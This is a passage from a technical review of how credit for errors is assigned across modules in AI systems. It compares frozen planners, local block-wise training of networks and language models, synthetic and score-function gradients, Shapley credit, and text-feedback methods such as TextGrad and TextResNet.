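Zhang's results separate the effect of the arrangement from that of training. The 7-billion-parameter model with a single web search gave exactly the right answer 26% of the time on average across four sets of multi-step reasoning questions. It reached 38% when GPT-4o mini ran its searches, before any extra training. Reinforcement learning on 180 questions, with 12 attempts at each, raised this to 41%.

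Most of the improvement therefore came from combining two untrained models. Part of it was due to GPT-4o mini's own ability, since it scored about 34% when it searched and answered without the planner. Search-R1, which trains one model both to search and to answer, averaged 45% on the same measure. Zhang's system beat Search-R1 on one of the four sets, and the two were level on average under a looser measure that accepts the correct answer anywhere in the response.

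Training contributed more in RLTR. On 855 factual questions in Chinese, the 8-billion-parameter version answered 35.3% correctly with tools but no extra training. Using reinforcement learning to train a single model to both plan and answer raised this to 45.2%, and RLTR reached 51.6%. These scores are better evidence than the 8% to 12% gains in planning that Li and colleagues also report, because the planning measure was the completeness of the tool calls, which RLTR's reward encourages.

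The 6.4-point gain cannot be credited entirely to freezing the summariser, because the reward also changed. On 925 runs that people had labelled correct or incorrect, the completeness reward agreed with the labels 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the answer-based reward. Supervised fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because it trains a model to imitate example runs and uses no reward during training. With this method, training only the planner led by 3 points for the larger model and 2.3 for the smaller one.

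With AI-SearchPlanner, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.597, up from 0.539 with an ordinary search. Accuracy rose most on questions that need several pieces of evidence, such as those in MuSiQue, where it went from 0.229 to 0.355. On TriviaQA, which mostly tests single facts, accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.800.

Mei and colleagues then attached the trained planner to other answering models without retraining it. Replacing an ordinary search with the planner raised accuracy from 0.535 to 0.610 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.620 to 0.648 with DeepSeek-R1. The answering model could therefore be swapped, at least among these models, even though the planner had learned from the results of only one of them. This probably worked partly because the planner passes on ordinary text, which any capable language model can read.

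Kimi's swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. But a single agent that discarded old tool results when its context filled up reached 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage may come from better use of limited context. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm improved the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of performance in at most a third of the time.

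These comparisons are between a system with a frozen part and a single model or agent. They do not show whether a separate planner and answerer would do better if both were trained, so they do not measure how much freezing reduces performance.

### Is joint training of the whole stack still impractical?

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a 2025 survey by Li, Chen and colleagues, covers systems that research a question over many steps. It reports that developers were moving towards hierarchies with a planner, a coordinator and several executors, but could not yet train the whole hierarchy end to end. According to the survey, training a planner connected directly to a few tools made each attempt shorter and less variable, gave cleaner learning signals and worked with existing software. The trained planner could then be added to the full hierarchy, where the other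 parts remained replaceable.

Sang and colleagues describe a shift towards "model-native" agents, in which end-to-end training builds planning, tool use and memory into one model. Their examples include OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which the company trained to carry out the whole research process. This shift doesn't contradict the point above, because it largely removes the hierarchy. One network takes over jobs that separate modules used to do, so training it avoids the problem of training a planner, a coordinator and executors together.

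The judgement still seems to hold for large commercial systems built as hierarchies of separate agents, though their developers may do more than they disclose. Moonshot was still freezing its subagents in February 2026. A survey from May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found no other public industrial system whose developers reported training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and found Moonshot's account too incomplete to reproduce. Joint training is easier with two or three small modules than with a hundred subagents.

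Moonshot used both approaches in Kimi K2.5, training the image encoder jointly with the language model but freezing the subagents under the orchestrator. The interfaces between these modules may explain the difference. The encoder passes numbers to the language model, so backpropagation can compute how each encoder weight affects the error. The orchestrator and its subagents exchange text over many steps, and the outcome is a single score at the end, which gives far less information about which of a hundred subagents should change.

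### Which weights have to learn

Agent systems are too large and varied to show exactly where learning is needed. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) studied this question in networks small enough to freeze one group of weights at a time. In their task, N-parity, the network receives one binary digit per step and must report whether the last N digits contain an odd or even number of ones, so a larger N requires a longer memory. For N = 3, if the last three digits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even".

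The network grew by one module for each increase in N. Each module had recurrent weights, which connect its neurons to each other, and feedforward weights, which carry activity from the previous module. A new module started as a copy of the previous one. In the standard procedure, Hamidi and colleagues froze every earlier module and trained only the newest, so even their fully trained network learned one module at a time. With at least 10 neurons per module, the network solved a new value of N after every pass through the training data, and one network had reached N = 200 when they stopped it.

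They then froze one group of weights in the new modules as well:

- **Recurrent weights frozen.** They trained the first module on N = 2, copied its recurrent weights into every later module, and trained only the feedforward weights. With five neurons per module, the network reached about N = 15, compared with about 10 for an ordinary network without modules. With 10 neurons per module, freezing had no visible cost.
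- **Feedforward weights frozen.** They trained the connections between the first two modules, copied these into every later module, and trained only the recurrent weights. The network failed whenever N was 3 or more, and larger modules did not rescue it.

The number of weights does not explain the difference. A five-neuron module has 20 recurrent weights and 25 feedforward ones, so both versions left a similar number free to learn. Two other measurements also suggest that the feedforward weights matter more. They changed more from one module to the next during normal training than the recurrent weights did, and adding random noise to them did more damage.

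In this network, a module could reuse another module's internal components but had to learn how to interpret its predecessor's output. Flamingo and BLIP-2 similarly used trained connectors between large frozen models. A planner is loosely similar, since it learns which questions to send to the frozen modules and how to use their replies.

Parity is unusually well suited to reuse, however, because each module does nearly the same job as the one before it, with one more digit to remember. The frozen recurrent weights had already learned the N = 2 version, so the experiment does not show that untrained weights would be enough. Training the connections works when the frozen modules already have the abilities the task needs. If a module lacks them, as when a language model trained only on text has to handle images, a connector can pass information in, but the module can use it only in ways its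 existing weights allow.

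## Can every module learn from its own local signal?

A frozen module needs no credit assignment, but it cannot improve. Alternatively, every module can learn from a loss on its own output, with a stop-gradient at each boundary. R4 permits this arrangement, which is at L2.

Researchers call this local, greedy or block-wise training, and most study it by cutting an ordinary deep network into a few consecutive blocks. These blocks have no specifications, so researchers have to invent a local loss for each, and the results depend heavily on which losses they choose.

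The main motive for local training is efficiency. In backpropagation, each layer must store its activations (the values it computed in the forward pass) until the gradient returns from the layers above. A locally trained block can update immediately and free that memory.

### Greedy InfoMax, step by step

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, trained networks this way without labels. Their algorithm, Greedy InfoMax, uses the fact that nearby parts of an image tend to have something in common, such as the object or the lighting. For images, it works like this:

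1. Cut a 64 × 64-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches.
2. Run the first module on each patch to get a list of numbers, z.
3. For one patch, collect several candidates: the output for a patch further down the same column, which is the correct match, and outputs for patches drawn at random from the batch.
4. Give each candidate z′ the score exp(z′ᵀ W z), where W is a matrix that the module learns along with its other parameters.
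5. Compute the loss, called InfoNCE, as −log(score of the correct match ÷ sum of all the scores).
6. Update the first module and W with the gradient of this loss.
7. Pass z through a stop-gradient to the second module, which repeats the procedure with its own outputs, matrix and loss.

Suppose the correct candidate scores 6 and the other three score 2, 1 and 1. The correct one has 6/10 of the total, so the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If all four scored the same, the loss would be −log 0.25, or about 1.39. A module can lower its loss only by keeping information that nearby patches share. Löwe and colleagues argue that this makes the loss suitable for stacking modules, because it trains each one to preserve information about its input.

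They tested the trained network by freezing it and fitting a linear classifier to its final output. They compared the network with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which uses the same kind of loss but trains the whole network end to end. The image network was a 50-layer ResNet, a standard design, split into three modules. In the speech tests, the classifier had to identify either the speaker or the phone (a distinct speech sound) being spoken.

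| Training method | Object in image | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy InfoMax | 81.9% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| CPC, end to end | 80.5% | 99.6% | 64.9% |
| Labels, end to end | 71.4% | 98.9% | 77.7% |
| Labels, one loss per module | 65.2% | 98.7% | 73.4% |

The lead over CPC on images is too small to be meaningful, since CPC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. Isolating the modules seems to have made no difference on images and lowered accuracy by about two points on phones. Training on labels did worse on images, probably because the image set has few labelled examples. With labels, isolation lowered accuracy by six points on images and four on phones, so the choice of local loss matters.

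Training all three modules at once used 7.0 GB of memory, only slightly less than the 7.7 GB for CPC. Training one module at a time and storing its outputs for the next reduced memory much more, to 2.5 GB for the first module. But it also reduced accuracy to 79.8%, and the later modules overfitted more.

### How a local loss discards what a later module needs

Suppose module A reads two facts about a product review. The first, u, is 1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. The second, v, is 1 if the review is genuine and −1 if it is fake. All four combinations of u and v are equally common. The system should output 2u for a genuine review and 0 for a fake one. A can pass only one number, z, to module B, which can apply any function to it.

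A's local loss comes from an auxiliary head, a small extra network that predicts the target directly from z and that developers discard after training. Here the head can only multiply z by a constant. We can compare two outputs that A might learn:

| u | v | Target | z = u | z = 2u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

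With z = u, the head's best constant is 1, and its mean squared error is 1. With z = 2u + v, the best constant is 0.4, and the error is 1.2. The local loss therefore favours z = u, which drops v. Without v, B cannot tell genuine reviews from fake ones, and its error cannot fall below 1. If A had sent 2u + v, z would have had a different value in each case, and B could have reached an error of 0.

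The head causes the problem because it is weaker than B. Keeping v doesn't lower the head's loss, so training A on that loss doesn't push A to keep v. A head as flexible as B would also reach an error of 0 with 2u + v, but a head that matches everything above a module takes as much compute to run as the layers it stands in for.

*Interlocking Backpropagation* (Gomez, Key and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in a ResNet split into four modules and trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Under local training, the early modules classified images better by themselves than when gradients could cross one boundary. But the later modules added little, and the whole network was less accurate. Each module was trained to solve the entire task alone, so the network gained little from its depth.

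### Preserving information

One remedy is to add a loss that penalizes discarding information. In the review example, a second head could try to reconstruct u and v from z, and it would fail on v whenever A sent only u. InfoPro (Wang et al., 2021) adds a reconstruction loss of this kind. Greedy InfoMax uses a matching task chosen for a similar purpose.

A loss of this kind helps only if it preserves the right information. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) added an InfoNCE loss to the usual prediction loss in a small language model with two blocks. The gap in prediction loss between this model and end-to-end training grew from 0.028 to 0.154 nats. The model could pick out the correct match for InfoNCE from a text's position and source document, without learning anything about what came next.

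### Letting gradients cross one boundary

Interlocking backpropagation instead trains each module on the loss at a nearby later module's head. In the two-step version, module 1 learns from the loss at module 2's head, module 2 from the loss at module 3's head, and so on up to the final output, so each gradient crosses only one module boundary. In the review example, A would learn from the error measured after B, which favours 2u + v.

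The pairs overlap, so the final loss can influence early modules indirectly. It changes module 3, which changes the loss that trains module 2, which changes the loss that trains module 1. Gomez and colleagues tested whether this mattered by merging neighbouring modules into isolated blocks of twice the size. These blocks did better than the original small modules but worse than the overlapping pairs.

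On images, the method recovered most or all of the lost accuracy:

| Network and task | Local | One boundary | Two boundaries | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 94.20% | 95.05% | 95.42% | 95.20% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 75.02% | 78.09% | 77.84% | 76.71% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 72.05% | 74.45% | 76.27% | 75.60% |

On language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, local and interlocking training still did worse than end-to-end training after the same number of steps. But with four modules, each step took less than half as long, so both methods were ahead at any given time during an eight-day run. The comparison somewhat favors them because the end-to-end system did not split its batches into smaller pieces to keep idle processors busy, as large training runs usually do. Each setting was also run only once.

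Interlocking backpropagation gets these results without gradient isolation. One module's loss also changes its neighbour, which makes the method L3, although no gradient travels far.

### When local training provably reaches the same optimum

Training a module on its own local loss does not have to lose information. Suppose we train module A on a substitute loss, freeze it, and then train module B on the global loss. This reaches the global optimum if the frozen A is part of some optimal pair of A and B. It is difficult to find a substitute loss that produces such an A without knowing B's parameters.

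Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, found one for a restricted case. Their theorem covers a classifier with two modules and two classes, positive and negative. It has four conditions:

- B computes a score w·φ(z) + b from A's output z. B learns w and b, while φ is a fixed function.
- The vector φ(z) always has the same length.
- The loss never rises when a positive example's score increases, and never falls when a negative example's score increases. It may also include a penalty on large w.
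- For every pair of training examples from different classes, A places the two as far apart, measured after φ, as any two points can be.

If all four hold, the best B for this A gives the lowest global loss that any A and B could reach. For example, suppose φ(z) has length 1 and no negative entries. Two such vectors are furthest apart when they are at right angles, so A could send every positive example to (1, 0) and every negative one to (0, 1). No other arrangement would let B reach a lower loss. Training A requires knowing only which pairs of examples belong to different classes, and it never uses w or b. "Kernel" refers to the function that measures how similar two examples are after φ.

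Most standard classifiers end in a linear layer, so they meet the first condition, and rescaling the activations before that layer satisfies the second. The fourth condition is much harder to meet because it requires A to separate the training examples completely, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a module that separates them only partially. In language modelling, no module could meet it exactly, because the same text can have different continuations and A cannot map one input to two outputs.

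The first condition also means that B is a single linear layer, so almost the whole network is in A and trains end to end. The theorem doesn't cover the review example, because using v required a more complicated function than that. It applies where a later module has little left to compute, which is also where information loss is easiest to avoid.

The test results were consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, an 18-layer ResNet scored 94.93% with modular training and 94.91% with end-to-end training. A 152-layer ResNet scored 95.73% with modular training and 95.87% end to end. Once A was trained, B reached 94.88% with only one labelled image per class, although A had learned from pairs drawn from the full training set. Duan and colleagues left the proof for more than two modules to future work.

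A later survey by Duan and Príncipe (2021), *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, covers three families of methods with some proof of optimality. One uses a substitute loss, as above. The other two, target propagation and synthetic gradients, estimate a target or a gradient for each module from the modules that follow it. Only substitute losses had matched end-to-end training on competitive networks. On ImageNet, one such method trained a 19-layer network as two modules and reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 69.7% end to end. The survey considers only classification with feedforward networks, and Duan and Príncipe acknowledge that some of the methods have less general guarantees than backpropagation.

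### Giving every block the original input

Two methods from 2025 avoid the information problem by changing what passes between blocks. Both borrow from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages.

*DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) trains each block to handle one range of noise levels. During training, a block receives the original input and a noisy version of the correct answer, and learns to predict the clean answer. It doesn't need the output of any other block, so developers can train the blocks separately. In use, the system starts from pure noise, and each block moves the estimate part of the way towards its prediction. For example, a block that reduces the noise level from 4 to 1 moves the estimate three quarters of the way, so an estimate of 5 with a prediction of 1 would become 2.

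Since every block sees the original input, an early block cannot discard anything that a later one needs. The designer also decides in advance that the interface carries an estimate of the answer with a known amount of noise, which is closer to a specification than anything an ordinary hidden layer has.

Shing and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as end-to-end training on several kinds of transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It needs to hold the activations of only one block at a time, so splitting a network into four blocks should cut activation memory to a quarter. The language-model tests used 12-layer models, which are small by current standards. These models were also trained to remove noise, so the results do not show how much training blocks separately would harm ordinary next-word prediction.

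*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) applies a similar idea to classifying small images, with each layer learning to clean up a noisy label. Li and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier backpropagation-free methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version, every layer's loss also helps to train a shared set of label vectors, so the layers are not fully isolated. They accept that their layers do not learn representations in the usual sense, because the designer has already decided what each layer's output should look like.

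### Local training of language models

The clearest measurements for ordinary language modelling date from autumn 2026. Moon and colleagues trained models with 125 million and 400 million parameters as one, two or four blocks. Each block except the last had an auxiliary head that predicted the next token. The larger model read about 7.5 billion tokens.

The blocks behaved much like the early modules in Gomez's ResNet. The first block's head predicted almost as well as the whole network, and later blocks barely improved on it. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia" but caution that the result does not prove the first block discarded particular information.

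A stronger head helped, as the review example would suggest. Replacing a simple head with one that contained a transformer layer closed 22% to 41% of the gap. Training the first block to predict the next two tokens, instead of only the next one, also helped. Doing the same with later blocks made the result worse, possibly because too few layers remained to use the extra information.

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scaled local training to 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods usually gave each auxiliary head its own readout, the large matrix that converts a model's internal numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. In SOLO, every auxiliary head uses a read-only copy of the final module's readout from the previous training step, and only the final loss trains the original.

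The table gives each study's best results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Moon and colleagues report differences in nats, converted here to percentages.

| Model | Modules | Increase in perplexity over end-to-end training | Peak memory per processor, end to end → local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 400 million | 2 | 2.7% | 29.2 → 21.0 GiB |
| Moon, 400 million | 4 | 6.4% | 29.2 → 15.8 GiB |
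| SOLO, 340 million | 2 | 3.6% | 29.6 → 15.8 GB |
| SOLO, 340 million | 4 | 11.2% | 29.6 → 11.2 GB |
| SOLO, 1.3 billion | 2 | 3.1% | 48.9 → 32.7 GB |
| SOLO, 1.3 billion | 4 | 9.2% | 48.9 → 20.9 GB |
| SOLO, 2 billion | 2 | 3.1% | 48.0 → 42.9 GB |
| SOLO, 2 billion | 4 | 6.1% | 48.0 → 26.7 GB |

The two studies used different texts and measured memory differently, so their rows are not directly comparable. Within each study, though, four modules always did worse than two. SOLO's average accuracy on six standard tests stayed within one percentage point of end-to-end training at every size.

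With four blocks and the best auxiliary heads, the heads added 48% to the training computation of Moon's larger model, and neither study gave the end-to-end model extra training to compensate. SOLO was usually slower than backpropagation when each processor held a full copy of the network, but it was faster when Yin and colleagues split a 96-layer model across eight processors, with one module on each. Activation memory fell from 17.4 to 2.5 GB, which allowed larger batches and raised the speed to as much as 1.44 times the best they measured for the standard backpropagation schedule.

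SOLO's gap shrinks as the models grow, but every model was trained on the same 15 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter also changes, from about 44 for the smallest model to 7.5 for the largest. Yin and colleagues found that the gap formed early and then stayed flat, which suggests that longer training would not widen it, at least over this range. Still, Kimi K2.5 has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest SOLO model, and its joint training stage alone used about a thousand times as many tokens. Nobody has shown that the gap stays small at that scale or with more than four modules.

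It is also debatable whether SOLO's signal is purely local. SOLO satisfies gradient isolation, because no module receives a gradient from another module's loss. But the shared readout carries what the final module has learned back to every earlier one, and Yin and colleagues themselves describe it as a backward channel. When private readouts replaced the shared one, closing this channel, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 22.8 to 28.1. Under a strict reading of R4, SOLO belongs at L3, because the global loss shapes how every module learns even though its gradient reaches only the last one.

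## How does credit cross a module boundary?

Some methods, unlike SOLO's shared readout, are designed to carry credit across a module boundary. The interface between the modules largely determines which of these methods a developer can use. If modules exchange numbers, derivatives can pass back through the interface. If a module picks a document or writes a message, the developer has to estimate the effect of that choice. If a module runs on another company's servers, the developer may see only its inputs and outputs.

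### Backpropagation between modules

In the two-module example, A's gradient was error · b · x, where b is the rate at which B's output changes with its input. When an interface carries many numbers, this rate becomes a table called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of an output and an input. For a chain of modules with outputs h₁ to h_K, backpropagation multiplies the tables together:

∂L/∂h₁ = ∂L/∂h_K · ∂h_K/∂h_{K−1} · … · ∂h₂/∂h₁

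Module 1 then multiplies the result by ∂h₁/∂θ₁ to get the gradient for its own parameters θ₁. It doesn't need the other modules' parameters, only a list with one entry for each number in its output, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that number. In the example, B sends back 2 · 3 = 6, and A multiplies this by its input, 2, to get 12.

The drawback is that a module must wait for the full forward and backward pass before it can update. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) calls this "locking". If many systems use the output of one shared module, that module can train only as fast as the slowest of them.

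### Predicting the gradient

Jaderberg and colleagues avoid the wait by predicting what the later modules will send back. The prediction is a synthetic gradient, and one round of training works like this:

1. A sends its output z to B.
2. A small predictor attached to B immediately returns an estimate of ∂L/∂z. It uses z and, in some versions, the correct answer.
3. A updates its parameters with this estimate.
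4. Once B has computed the true gradient, the predictor adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between the two.

In the two-module example, the true gradient is b(bz − t), where t is the target. With b = 3 this equals 9z − 3t, so a linear predictor with weights 9 and −3 would be exact. But b changes as B learns, so the predictor has to keep adjusting its weights. If b falls to 2, the correct weights become 4 and −2.

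A network can also have a predictor at every boundary. Each predictor learns from the next one's estimate, passed back through the module between them, much as temporal-difference learning trains a prediction on a later one. Jaderberg and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictors' errors did not build up, even across many layers.

One of their experiments shows what happens when credit cannot cross. Network A received a stream of handwritten digits and output, every four steps, how many were odd. Network B ran once every four steps and had to output how many 3s had appeared in the last 16 digits, using only messages from A. Counting odd digits does not require telling a 3 from a 5, so A's loss did not train it to pass on that distinction. Without feedback from B, A never learned to send a useful message, and B failed. With synthetic gradients, B became about as accurate as under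 end-to-end training. A reached its final accuracy in less than half as many steps, because it could update four times as often.

Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, proved that training still converges with an imperfect predictor if the error it introduces stays below a fixed fraction of the true gradient. However, a predictor that is too simple can rule out some of the original solutions and create false ones, where training stops early. Linear predictors worked well with squared error but did badly with a logarithmic loss on classes that are easy to separate, because the true gradient then looks like a step function. The estimates were also worse in layers further from the loss.

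A's update receives no gradient directly from B's loss. But B's loss trained the predictor, so this is cross-module credit, and the system is at L3 or above.

### When the interface is a choice

A retriever's choice of documents has no derivative, but its probability of choosing each one changes smoothly with its parameters. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, makes use of this. If m is the message a module chose and R is the score the system then received,

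∂/∂θ E[R] = E[R · ∂/∂θ log p(m; θ)]

where E means the average over many attempts. The formula follows from the fact that the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p. In practice, the developer runs the system, looks at the score, and makes the chosen message more likely in proportion to it.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that the method needs access only to the score and the sender's own probabilities. Whatever happens after the choice can be non-differentiable or entirely unknown.

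Suppose module A sends a message with probability p = 0.5, and the system scores 1 if A sends it and 0 otherwise. A computes p from a number a using the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, show that for a unit like this, the gradient with respect to a can be estimated as (h − p) · R, where R is the score and h is 1 if A sends the message and 0 if it does not. The true gradient is 0.25, which is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two scores.

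| A's choice | Score | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 0.5 from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the message | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Does not send it | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both versions are unbiased, meaning that each one's estimates average to the true gradient. They differ in variance, which is how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The 0.5 in the last column is a baseline, which leaves the average unchanged because h − p averages to zero. Here it also removes all the scatter.

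Other modules can bring the scatter back. Suppose module C randomly adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1 from it, regardless of what A does. With the same baseline, A's estimate is 0.75 half the time and −0.25 the other half. The average is still 0.25, but half the updates push A in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues prove that a baseline may depend on anything the choice does not influence. If A's baseline is 0.5 plus C's contribution, every estimate is 0.25 again. But this requires knowing what C contributed, which is itself the structural credit assignment problem.

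Credit is even harder to assign for long messages because the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled values. A language model that writes a 200-token message makes 200 choices, and a single score may be the only feedback on all of them.

A system can mix both kinds of interface. Under Schulman and colleagues' general rule, each sampled choice gets a score-function term based only on the losses it can affect, and backpropagation handles every path that has derivatives. In the Suez example, the language model would learn from the gradient of its loss on "1869", and the retriever would learn from its probability of picking each passage and the loss that followed.

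### Treating a choice as continuous

The straight-through estimator is a shortcut for cases where the receiving module does have derivatives. In the forward pass, the message is still 0 or 1. In the backward pass, the training program acts as if the message could have taken any value and lets the gradient through.

The name covers two versions (*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, 2025). One replaces the derivative of the choice with 1, and the other replaces it with the slope of the probability, p(1 − p). In the message example, the score equals h, so it rises one-for-one with h. The first version gives 1, which has the right sign but is four times too large, while the second gives the correct value, 0.25. Neither estimate depends on whether A sent the message.

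The second version was exact only because the score was linear in h. Suppose the score is h³ instead. It is still 1 when A sends the message and 0 when it does not, so the true gradient is still 0.25. But the slope of h³ is 3h², which is 3 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 0. The estimates become 0.75 and 0, and their average is 0.375 instead of 0.25, a bias that more samples do not remove.

The harm from the straight-through estimator varies. *MuProp* (2015) says the estimator works well in practice, though the paper's unbiased alternative did significantly better on some tasks. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports a larger effect. Test accuracy levelled off below about 93% when the hidden layer used the version with a derivative of 1, but exceeded 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and only the output layer used straight-through.

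### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A's improved baseline, 0.5 plus C's contribution, is the average score the system would get if C did the same thing and A chose at random as usual. Subtracting it from the actual score leaves the difference A's choice made, which is called counterfactual credit. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) describes COMA, a method that uses this credit for teams of reinforcement-learning agents by comparing each outcome with an average over the actions one agent could have taken.

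The earlier test of fault, which corrected one module and measured how much the loss fell, gives credit of the same kind. It needs no derivatives or probabilities, so it also suits modules that a developer can replace but not open. The difficulty is that the answer can depend on which versions of the other modules are in place. Suppose a developer has improved versions of modules A and B, and tests every combination:

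| Version of A | Version of B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.40 |
| Improved | Old | 0.50 |
| Old | Improved | 0.45 |
| Improved | Improved | 0.80 |

Improving both modules, A and B, adds 0.40. Starting from the old system, improving A alone adds 0.10 and improving B alone adds 0.05, which leaves 0.25 unexplained. Starting from the improved system, reverting A alone removes 0.35 and reverting B alone removes 0.30, a total of 0.65, which exceeds the whole gain. The totals differ because the modules help each other, and the first comparison leaves out the 0.25 this adds while the second counts it twice.

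The Shapley value averages a module's contribution over every order in which the improvements could be made. A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.225. B adds 0.05 if first and 0.30 if second, so its credit is 0.175. The two credits now sum to 0.40.

Shapley credit takes many runs to compute, because the number of combinations doubles with each module. Five modules need 32 and ten need 1,024, and each combination has to run on enough tasks to give a reliable score. Splitting the shared 0.25 evenly is a convention, and it gives A a credit of 0.225, more than twice what a developer would gain by installing the improved A alone. Zehle reports that a system called HiveMind uses Shapley credit to tune the prompts of language-model agents, but *CANTANTE* itself drops the requirement that credits add up to the total score.

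### Feedback in words

In a pipeline of language models, developers often tune the prompts and leave the weights frozen. A prompt has no derivative, but another language model can read a wrong answer and explain what went wrong. TextGrad, a 2025 method, passes these explanations backwards through the pipeline. A language model criticises the final output, turns that criticism into advice for the previous module, and continues back to the first module. TextGrad then uses the advice for each module to rewrite its prompt.

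If we count a prompt as a parameter, this is credit assignment across modules and belongs at L3 or above on Borotschnig's scale, but if only weights count, the same system is at L0.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, argue that in long chains this advice often reaches the wrong module. They trace the problem to how the modules work. Each one reads its input and writes a completely new text, so the result no longer shows what came from earlier modules and what the latest one added. The criticism then mixes the two as well. They describe three ways this goes wrong:

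- **Signal blockage.** By the time the advice reaches the module that caused the error, it is too vague to act on.
- **Downstream over-correction.** A later module changes its prompt to make up for bad input, although it handled that input faithfully.
- **Upstream pollution.** An earlier module that did its job correctly gets blamed for a later module's mistake, and changes.

One test question was which engine for medium-duty trucks Chevrolet also used in its intermediate and pony cars. The correct answer is the Big Block, but the system answered with the small-block V8. TextGrad's advice started as a request to review which engine family suits heavier vehicles. After passing back through two modules, it had become a request to "improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types", and the system never learned to search for the Big Block.

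TextResNet changes the pipeline in four ways. First, a module adds to the text it receives instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_{l−1} ⊕ Δ_l

Here h_{l−1} is what came in, Δ_l is what module l contributes, and ⊕ adds that contribution to a shared record under its own label. Each module receives only the fields it needs, so its input does not grow with the length of the chain.

Second, a language model called the projector splits the criticism of each module into two parts, one about the module's own work and one about its input. Third, the criticism of the module's work guides changes to its prompt, while the criticism of its input goes to the earlier module. If the fault is entirely local, the earlier module receives an explicit stop signal, a verbal equivalent of the stop-gradient. If the fault is entirely in the input, the current module's prompt stays as it is. In the Chevrolet case, the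 projector found that the last module had followed its hints faithfully, so it left that module alone and asked for hints that name the exact engine family.

Fourth, a scheduler picks which prompt to rewrite. It counts each module's local faults, ρ_k, since its last update and picks module k with probability proportional to exp(ρ_k/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the worst module. With τ = 1 and counts of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

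### Does TextResNet's routing work?

Huang and colleagues tested the method on multi-step questions (HotpotQA), programming (BigCodeBench), biomedical questions (PubMedQA) and database search (STaRK-Prime). Higher scores are better on all four.

| Method | HotpotQA | BigCodeBench | PubMedQA | STaRK-Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 33.9 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 39.8 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
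| DSPy | 44.9 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 37.9 | 60.3 | 41.8 |

TextResNet beats TextGrad by a large margin on HotpotQA partly because TextGrad made the system worse than it was with its original prompts. Its lead over DSPy, a stronger baseline, is small except in programming, where the test had only 70 tasks. DSPy here used the MIPRO optimiser, which, according to Zehle, treats all the prompts as a single parameter and does not divide credit among modules.

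There is better evidence that the projector can identify which module caused an error. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the first module's outputs so that they no longer matched the questions, the projector correctly traced the last module's errors to that module's input 96% of the time. Four annotators who read feedback from 50 training runs judged about 85% of TextResNet's messages to be specific and sent to the right module, compared with about 25% of TextGrad's.

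It is less clear how much routing contributes to the final score. TextGrad scored 24.9 on HotpotQA. Adding text instead of rewriting it raised the score to 32.2, then adding the projector raised it to 36.7, routing to 37.7 and the scheduler to 46.2. The one-point gain from routing and the gain of more than eight from the scheduler can mislead because, as the Shapley example shows, they depend on the order in which the parts were added. The scheduler came last, so it got all the credit for working well with the other parts, including the projector, whose fault counts it relies on.

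Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that blocking limits the noise in long chains. If every module adds noise with variance σ² to the feedback, the total after 20 modules is 20σ². If each step instead has a probability p of blocking the accumulated noise, the total never exceeds σ²(1 − p)/p, which is σ² when p is one half. The argument assumes that the projector's decisions are independent of the size of the noise, and it ignores the possibility of blocking feedback that an earlier module needed.

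### Comparing several runs at once
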